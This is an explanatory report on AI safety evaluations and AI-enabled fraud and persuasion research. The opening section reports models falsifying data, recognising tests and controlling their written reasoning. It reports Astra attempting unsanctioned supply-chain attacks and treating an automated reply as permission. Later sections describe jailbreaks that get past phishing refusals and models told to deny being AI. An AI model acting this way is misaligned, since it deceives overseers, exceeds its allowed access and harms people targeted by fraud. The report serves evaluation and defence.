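Researchers mostly look for evaluation awareness in the chain of thought. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of it in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain Astra's better record.

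Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of its simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because of this awareness and because Apollo had only three days to test the model.

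All these figures leave out anything the model didn't write down, and Astra has more control over what it writes than earlier models had. In one exercise, OpenAI gave models a question and told them to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol, when the chains of thought were roughly 1,000 tokens long. A model with that much control might recognise a test without mentioning it, though these results don't show that Astra does.

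More realistic tests help, but removing every clue is hard. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox and took precautions to hide where the agent was running. It still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of AISI's recent research activity.

### Why AISI's test ranked the models the other way

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder plants harmful code in a component that other people's software relies on. AISI tested whether Astra would try this without being asked. It gave the model a hard hacking task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it seem that someone had left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the test environment, so Astra couldn't reach a real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

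Help Net Security reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or measure different actions. The card reports that Astra's count fell to 2 of 500 runs when AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

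Astra therefore did far better than Sol on the honeypot test and far worse on this one. Skill probably explains part of the reversal. OpenAI counted substantial attempts, while AISI's percentages are for completed attacks, which require both trying and succeeding. For example, a model that tries in 60% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts would complete an attack in 6% of runs. A more skilled model that tries in only 40% of runs but succeeds in three quarters of those attempts would complete an attack in 30% of runs. But AISI also found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

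The boundaries also differed. A model could recognise the bait in OpenAI's test as part of the test system, whereas AISI didn't originally tell models whether the internet was off limits. OpenAI says misbehaviour in coding tasks generally comes from overeagerness and from assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. The drop from 60 runs to 2 and Astra's requests for permission both fit that description. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. When Astra asked, it received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

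Astra may also have attacked because it realised that AISI's environment was fake. In its chain of thought, it often raised the possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it knew that no real system was at risk, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets are fake can do real damage when it is wrong. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they went out of bounds.

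## Phishing and impersonation: how they are automated, tested and restricted

Phishing lets an attacker get a password or money without exploiting a software flaw. The attacker sends a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender and asks the recipient to open a link, enter a password or make a payment. Spear phishing messages are written for one recipient, using facts about their work or life. The extra effort long limited their use. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches.

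### Which steps a model can take over

An automated campaign begins by collecting public facts about each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for a person, usually stopped after two to five sources and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the tool found the right person but little about them, and in 4% it described somebody else. Working by hand, the researchers needed about 23 minutes to research each target and 10 more to write the email, while the tool did both for about four cents.

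Czybik and colleagues started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees at a German university. Searching for those addresses turned up public information about 52% of the employees. Small models running locally on one graphics processor summarised that information, chose a plausible sender and wrote a phishing email, taking about 45 seconds per person. The researchers estimate that each email would cost just under three cents if an attacker rented such a processor for $2 an hour.

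Models can also keep up a conversation in text or by phone. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier research system called ViKing, which connects a language model to speech software and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

Repeating all this for thousands of people costs little, and each message can be worded differently, which weakens filters that look for text already reported as fraudulent. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. But an attacker who reuses sender names or web domains still leaves a pattern that defenders can block.

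Humans still do most of the work of getting the money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, in which a fraudster befriends or courts a victim for weeks before steering them to a fake investment site. The insiders said that senior specialists always took over for the payment stage. This stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. Somebody also has to run the fake site, calm victims who can't withdraw their money, and launder the proceeds. Banks can still intervene at this point. In Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, an 85-year-old retired doctor recalled that his bank had stopped a real scam against him by declining the transaction.

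### Trials that counted clicks

In the most direct experiments, researchers send people phishing emails and count how many click the link. A click can expose someone to an attack, but it doesn't show that they would have typed in a password or paid.

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people in 2024, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field, and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. In the control group, which received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The click rates in the other groups were 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same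 rates.

Heiding and Lermen ran the 2025 trial with older people in collaboration with Reuters journalists. They sent 108 volunteers from two Californian seniors' groups one to three emails each, written by several companies' chatbots. Twelve people (11%) clicked, but the volunteers received 268 emails in total, so the rate per email was about 4.5%. The study reports no control emails, so it can't show whether the models wrote more convincing phishing emails than an ordinary fraudster would have. It doesn't support a ranking of the models either. Meta's emails drew 8 clicks from 91 emails and DeepSeek's drew none from 40, but a true rate of 7% would still produce no clicks in 40 emails about one time in twenty.

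Czybik and colleagues ran by far the largest trial of personalised emails, as part of the German university's regular security training. They compared automated spear phishing with two generic emails, one adapted from an old training template and one written by a model. They also had a senior researcher write 100 personalised emails by hand, allowing seven minutes for each.

| Trial | Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
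|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | Ordinary phishing | about 25 | 12% |
| | One email by human experts | about 25 | 54% |
| | Automated, personal | about 25 | 54% |
| | Automated, personal, with human corrections | about 25 | 56% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | Written by chatbots | 108 | 11% after one to three emails |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | Generic, from a template | 1,918 | 4.1% |
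| | Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | Automated, personal | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| | Personal, written by hand | 99 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for automated spear phishing, which is the share of emails sent. The table uses emails delivered, as for the other groups.)

The first and last trials had different results on whether models match skilled people. In 2024 they tied, while in the larger trial the human-written emails did more than twice as well. This is partly because the human writers had different tasks. Heiding's experts wrote one email about a research opportunity for their whole group, whereas Czybik's researcher wrote a separate one for each person. Heiding's tool also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of its day, while Czybik's ran small models locally, as an attacker might to avoid detection. The 2024 trial's groups of about 25 people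 were also too small to establish a tie. By the Wilson interval, 14 clicks from 26 people are consistent with a true click rate anywhere from 35% to 71%.

Heiding's participants had signed up to receive emails, while the university had warned its staff a week ahead and told them to delete anything suspicious. The drop from 54% to 10% therefore does not mean that automated phishing got worse.

Personalising an email probably raises the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report, because most of the staff who received generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less. Among staff who did have public information, the click rate for the model's generic email ranged from 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much information there was, and averaged about 6.8%. The personalised emails were clicked about one and a half times as often as that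 email and about twice as often as the old template. These comparisons are rough because they rely on only about 300 people for each generic email.

Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalized emails, compared with over 12% for everyone else. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the facts that would have made the emails convincing. A stronger model might not have this problem, and none of these trials tested a 2026 frontier model.

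Other recent studies ask people to rate emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails that a model had built from social media posts as realistic and not very suspicious, and the more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) warns that such ratings need to be kept separate from behaviour in the field. People judging emails for a study are looking for fraud, which they rarely do when reading their own email.

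### What a personal email earns

Heiding and colleagues estimated the attacker's profit per hour from their own click rates and costs. In simplified notation, their formula is

profit per hour = (*m* × *p* × *q* − *c*) / *t* − *w*.

Here *m* is the money from one successful fraud, *p* the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click leads to payment, *c* the cost of one email, *t* the hours of human work that email takes, and *w* the hourly wage the attacker gives up.

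They set *m* at $136, an industry estimate, and *q* at 2.35%, the median share of visitors who become customers on legitimate commercial websites. With a 53.8% click rate, an automated email brings in 136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or $1.72 on average. Each email costs five cents and takes one minute of attention, so an hour's work yields about $100. Subtracting an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour leaves the attacker about $95.

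The experts' email brought in almost the same amount, $1.73, but took 30 minutes. That is $3.44 an hour, about $2 less than the wage. In this model, automation's entire advantage is the time it saves.

The researchers estimate that building the tool also costs $16,120, and an attacker would have to email about 10,200 people to recover that. If the click rate were 10%, as at the German university, and everything else stayed the same, the profit would fall to about $11 an hour and the attacker would have to email about 90,000 people to break even.

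The least certain number is *q*, because nobody has measured how often a click on a phishing link leads to payment. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out the work after the click. On their figures, one payment takes about 79 emails and 79 minutes. If a person needed ten more hours to talk the victim into paying and to launder the money, the profit would fall from $95 to about $6 an hour. Cheap emails therefore help most in frauds that need little human work after the click, such as collecting passwords automatically.

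### A week of conversation

Long frauds have different costs, because most of the labour goes into talking. In one scam operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of staff did nothing but find victims and win their trust. This work is repetitive and mostly text, which suits a language model. Many such workers are themselves victims of trafficking.

To test whether a model could do it, the researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two new acquaintances for a week. One was a trained member of university staff, and the other was an agent that ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with software that kept notes on earlier chats and paced the replies like a person's. The volunteers thought both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment site. The agent succeeded with 46%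 of the volunteers and the human with 18%.

Those percentages correspond to ten people and four, a gap of six. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which may have affected the result. The staff members had six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice. Volunteers did report significantly more trust in the agent, and several said it was a good listener. The experiment is decent evidence that a 2025 model could build trust over a week, but much weaker evidence that the agent could have persuaded anyone to hand over their savings, since installing a free app risks very little.

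### Cloned voices and synthetic video

Cloning a particular person's voice is cheap. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered cloning for as little as $5 a month. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each and ran two experiments.

In the first, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" only 11% of the time.

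In the second experiment, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips, but most clips lasted only a few seconds. A listener who suspects a clone will therefore do slightly better than guessing, but one who expects to hear a relative will usually accept the voice.

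Bhatti and colleagues tested generic synthetic voices reading the opening lines of scam calls. Their 22 listeners correctly identified voices as human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. Guessing would have produced a score near 50%, so listeners seem to have heard some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers instead conclude that people can't tell the difference. The real recordings came from two people reading a script with "um" and pauses written in, which may have sounded less natural than the software. With only two human and two artificial speakers, the result may reflect those four voices more than synthetic speech in general.

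All these listeners were judging strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people know the voices of partners and close friends very well, so a clone that deceives a stranger may not deceive someone who knows the speaker. Fear and a bad phone line would help the fraudster, though none of the listeners in these experiments was frightened. Training may not help listeners much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but didn't make their answers more accurate.

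Results for video vary more. Barrington and colleagues summarise studies in which viewers were slightly better than chance at telling real videos of people talking from fake ones, and a large study in which viewers recognised fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. Knowing how famous politicians speak probably helped them. Test clips also become outdated quickly. The 1,901 students in *Is this real?* judged clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, an older collection, so the study doesn't measure how well people detect videos from the newest generators.

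People can also recognize a fake and still fall for it. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research on scam calls in which people often complied after voicing suspicion.

### What the recorded cases establish

The best-documented case of voice impersonation is the call that imitated President Biden in January 2024 and told Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The number of voters who received it is estimated to be in the tens of thousands. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio with ElevenLabs received $150. The political consultant behind the call was fined $6 million and faced about two dozen criminal charges, and the phone company that carried it was fined $1 million.

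The firmest evidence that fraudsters routinely use AI comes from scam compounds. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. Fewer than 35% described automated greetings or one worker running several chats at once, and none described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. The insiders said the main obstacle to further automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for model use. The researchers found the insiders through charities and survivor networks, so they may not represent the whole industry.

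Official totals are much larger, but they include fraud that involved no AI. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, in more than 147,000 cases. These figures count complaints, so they leave out victims who never reported the crime. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency was laundered through accounts connected with scams over four years. That estimate depends on which accounts investigators attribute to scammers.

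OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, according to Heiding and Lermen. This figure covers several kinds of misuse and includes only the networks OpenAI caught. It does not measure how many networks OpenAI missed or how much money victims lost.

### Refusals and filters

A laboratory can train its models to refuse requests for phishing emails, but a good phishing email may be identical to a legitimate one. Heiding and colleagues found in 2024 that simple rewording got past most models' refusals. A year later, Heiding and Lermen sent each of six models 40 requests, of four types, for scam messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. The other four models each complied at least 70% of the time with at least one type of request.

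Romance scams are even harder to catch, since almost every message is friendly and harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran such conversations through three popular safety filters, including OpenAI's, which flagged none of them. A single instruction also made the models in their experiment deny being AI.

Models can also help detect phishing emails. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that it rarely flags legitimate mail. By the calculation in the previous section, a filter that wrongly blocked 15% of legitimate mail, which no office would accept, would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18.

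Other defences work even when the message is convincing. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login and limiting what any one account can access. Someone who gets a call from a supposed relative or manager can hang up and ring back on a known number.

### Controls on voices and likenesses

Consent gives developers a definite test for whether to allow a copy of a real person's voice or face. OpenAI applied this test to Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 it announced the model but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI said that any wide release should include a check that speakers had knowingly added their own voices, and a list of prominent people whose voices the service would refuse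 to create. A year later Voice Engine was still a limited preview. The restriction kept OpenAI's model from being used in fraud, but it did little to prevent voice-cloning fraud overall because anyone could buy cloning elsewhere.

OpenAI tightened the rules of its Sora video app after launching it in September 2025. At launch, users could put a living person into a video only if that person had recorded themselves and given permission, but historical figures had no such protection. In October, after users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI blocked his likeness at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same. It also strengthened its controls that month because the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness had appeared without his consent. To enforce a consent rule, a developer therefore needs a filter that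 recognises people who never signed up, even from a description that doesn't name them.

Provenance marks are meant to help people identify AI-generated recordings after they have left the developer's service. A visible label identifies a video as artificial. Signed metadata, as in the industry standard C2PA, records in the file which tool made it. A watermark hides a signal in the sound or picture itself. A fraudster can crop out a label, and taking a screenshot or uploading the file to another site often removes the metadata. Watermarks survive more changes, but heavy compression or deliberate editing can damage them, and someone has to run the right detector to find them. A missing mark does not prove that a recording is genuine, because many tools never add one. Marks also don't help a person answering the phone, who has no file to inspect.

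A deepfake video may still influence people who have read a label warning them about it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, researchers showed people a video about a man's supposed crime and asked whether he was guilty. The fake still influenced viewers who had received a warning.

### What system cards test

On fraud, current system cards mainly report whether the model refuses. OpenAI gave Astra agentic tasks taken from difficult real conversations, including requests to commit fraud, and graded both its actions and its final answers. It ran the tests without the product's outer safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra recognised harmful requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to act on them. OpenAI chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so it warns that the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

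This is useful evidence about an agent that could otherwise send the messages itself, but it doesn't measure how many people Astra would deceive if a user got past its refusals or asked for each harmless-looking part separately. Measuring that would require a trial with human participants, like those at the universities.

Amazon's report on a smaller model, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It lists social engineering among the offensive skills assessed but gives no figure for it, only results for security knowledge, hacking puzzles and practice networks.

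## Persuasion and manipulation: the experiments, and whether they affect release

System cards do not include human trials of fraud, but researchers have run large trials of political persuasion. In these, they measure how much people's opinions change, rather than counting clicks as in phishing trials.

### How a persuasion trial works

Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that a city should close its centre to private cars. A computer randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which chats with a model that argues for the closure, or a control group, which chats with a model about cooking. Then everyone rates the statement again.

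Say that both groups start with an average of 40, and that the treatment group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect of the argument is

(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

The control group matters because people's ratings can change for other reasons, such as having time to think about the question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so those influences should affect both equally.

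The 10-point shift is an average, so everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 and the rest not at all. The figure doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides.

Researchers ask the same people again weeks later to see whether the change lasts. If the treatment group then averages 45 and the control group 41, the remaining effect is 4 points, or 40% of the original. This comparison can be misleading if more annoyed or unconvinced people drop out of one group than the other.

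Detecting small effects requires very large trials. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 500 people give a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference between them. To shrink that margin to 0.4 points, each group would need about 30,000 people, although researchers need fewer if they account for each person's first rating.

### What makes a model persuasive

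*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three trials with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. They could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

Chatting with the models persuaded people more than reading a 200-word message from them, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

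Larger models were more persuasive, as many people had feared, with a gain of about 1.6 points for tenfold more computing power in training. But two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. Tailoring arguments to each person, another common fear, added only about 0.4 points, even when the model was given a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view.

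The researchers also trained models to persuade. They built a reward model from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of the open-weight models tested by 2.3 points. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

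Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to the other person's moral values, were sometimes less persuasive than those given only the general instruction to persuade.

The persuasive settings also produced more false claims. A model with web access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, using a lenient threshold that counted any claim scoring above 50 out of 100. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one trial.

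Lying doesn't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. Whatever the cause, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive.

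### Against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 trials compared models with each other, not with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a team at Oxford and AISI, compared models with skilled people. It first appeared in June 2026 and analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human.

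The human persuaders had several advantages. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

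| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in opinion, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | | about 13 points |

The AI systems included several models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

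The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance.

Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed did close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

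That experiment is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on writing more text and writing it faster. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. The result also suggests that the advantage might shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, but the study didn't test speech.

Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. False claims were about as strongly associated with changed opinions as true ones.

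People can change a rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could increase donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same company, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

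The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain. Most of it came from larger gifts, since the AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. The AI was also told to use a strategy that earlier research had found effective, while the canvassers had to type, which wasn't their usual way of working. Persuading someone to give a few pence of unexpected money to a well-known charity is also very different from persuading them to send their savings to a stranger.

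In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

### What carries over to people who can walk away

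Everyone in these trials had agreed to take part and was paid, so they had more reason to keep talking than a voter who gets a message about immigration from a stranger. The political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

Suppose a campaign contacts a million people and 1% of them stay for a conversation that moves them by 13 points. The average effect across everyone contacted is 0.13 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the follow-up, less than 0.02 points remains months later. The campaign would gain more from getting more people to stay than from using a somewhat more persuasive model.

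In the trials, nobody argued the other side between the conversation and the second rating, whereas voters in an election campaign hear competing arguments from opponents, friends and news reports. The human persuaders in the trials were also strangers to the participants, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

But the objection is weaker where people start the conversation themselves, because they have already chosen to listen and may come back many times. Hundreds of millions of people use general chatbots each week, some of them to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Keeping criminals away from a model does not reduce that risk. The experiments also do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, since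 most of the measurements cover only one conversation.

### What laboratories test

A laboratory needs to know how persuasive a model can be, whether it will try to manipulate people, and whether its attempts harm them. A highly persuasive model might refuse user requests for manipulation that a less persuasive one would accept. An attempt can also fail, or succeed without leaving the person worse off.

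OpenAI used to run two tests that mainly measured ability. One drew on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI's models answered these posts, and human judges compared the answers with those of forum users. GPT-4o and o1 scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human writers. The judges rated how persuasive the answers seemed, so the test didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

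In the other test, MakeMePay, one model played a fraudster and another played someone with $100 to spend. GPT-4.5 often obtained a payment by asking for only two or three dollars, so its success rate overstated how much money it could take. Nobody knows how closely the simulated victim resembled a real one.

Simulated people remain popular because they are cheap. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests how well models persuade other models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer reasoning models are much better at this than the previous generation, and that extra training can make a model harder to persuade. The training result may help to protect agents from manipulation by other agents, but it provides little evidence about how to protect people.

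Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version of the model was told to use manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. Another had the same kind of goal but was not told to manipulate, and was explicitly told not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

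A second model searched the policy conversations for eight signs of manipulation, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when that model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. A developer therefore can't assume that a model won't manipulate people just because its instructions never mention manipulation.

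The more manipulative version was often no more effective. On public policy, both versions were more effective than the cards on some measures, with no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in opinion, but the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. Still, the number of manipulative phrases a model uses appears to be a poor predictor of how many people it will persuade.

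The model did best on investments and worst on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. Participants in India usually responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A laboratory that tests only one subject in one country could therefore miss problems elsewhere.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may have been convinced by a good argument rather than manipulated. Participants risked only small bonuses, on funds and supplements the researchers invented. An ethics committee would almost certainly reject a trial that did real damage, so trials like this one can't directly measure serious harm.

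Other tests use no human participants and measure only whether a model will attempt persuasion. PersuSafety tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects whether they refuse. The safety organisation FAR.AI found in 2025 that many leading models often tried to persuade a simulated person on harmful topics, and that jailbreaks could make them more likely to try. Simulation can distort these results too. Gemini 3 Pro showed more signs of manipulation towards simulated participants than towards real ones.

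### Recorded influence operations

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The cases that laboratories have published show that many people are willing to use AI models for these operations, but that the operations have had little success.

In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 invented political characters on social media. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. That doesn't prove the operation failed, because the operators seem to have preferred building relationships slowly to getting sudden attention.

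OpenAI grades the influence operations it finds on a six-step scale, which runs from posts that stay within one community on one platform to operations that provoke a government response or a call for violence. Most of the operations it described in 2025 were near the bottom, and OpenAI said it had not generally seen them get more engagement by using AI.

The operations that laboratories catch may be the clumsier ones. The reports also measure reach, not changes in opinion. A post with 50,000 views may have persuaded nobody, and a long private conversation leaves no public trace even if it changes someone's mind.

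That second possibility has become more relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. These conversations are much closer to what the trials measured. Their effect is hard to establish, because an outsider would need a comparison group of similar voters whom the operation had not contacted.

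### Has persuasion ever held back a model?

Concern about manipulation affected a release in 2019, when there was much less evidence. OpenAI announced GPT-2 that February but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate fake posts and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August, and the complete model in November.

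OpenAI used the delay to study how people reacted to the text and to look for misuse. Readers in one survey found the complete model's writing only slightly more credible than the next smaller version's, and by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy of the model. The staged release gained a few months, but nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm.

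The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories and barred the release of any model that still rated High after safeguards. By spring 2025, the company's recent models had reached Medium for persuasion, one level below High, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

That April, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework, writing that persuasion does "not fit the criteria for inclusion". The revised framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and OpenAI was still linking to this version when it rated Astra in September 2026. Some later reports still list harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas, including Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's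 rewrite of the framework could change the categories again.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, is measurable, is severe, is new compared with the tools of 2021, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI doesn't say which of these criteria persuasion fails. The most likely are severity, because OpenAI sets that bar so high, and the last criterion, because changed opinions mostly fade and opponents can respond, although an election result stands even if voters' opinions later drift back.

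OpenAI argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for labelling AI-generated content. It handles the rest by prohibiting political campaigning and lobbying in its product rules and by investigating misuse. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover harmful manipulation.

Critics were unconvinced. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger thezvi objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had valued the old persuasion category because other laboratories' frameworks lacked one, and he noted that persuasion had not even become a research category.

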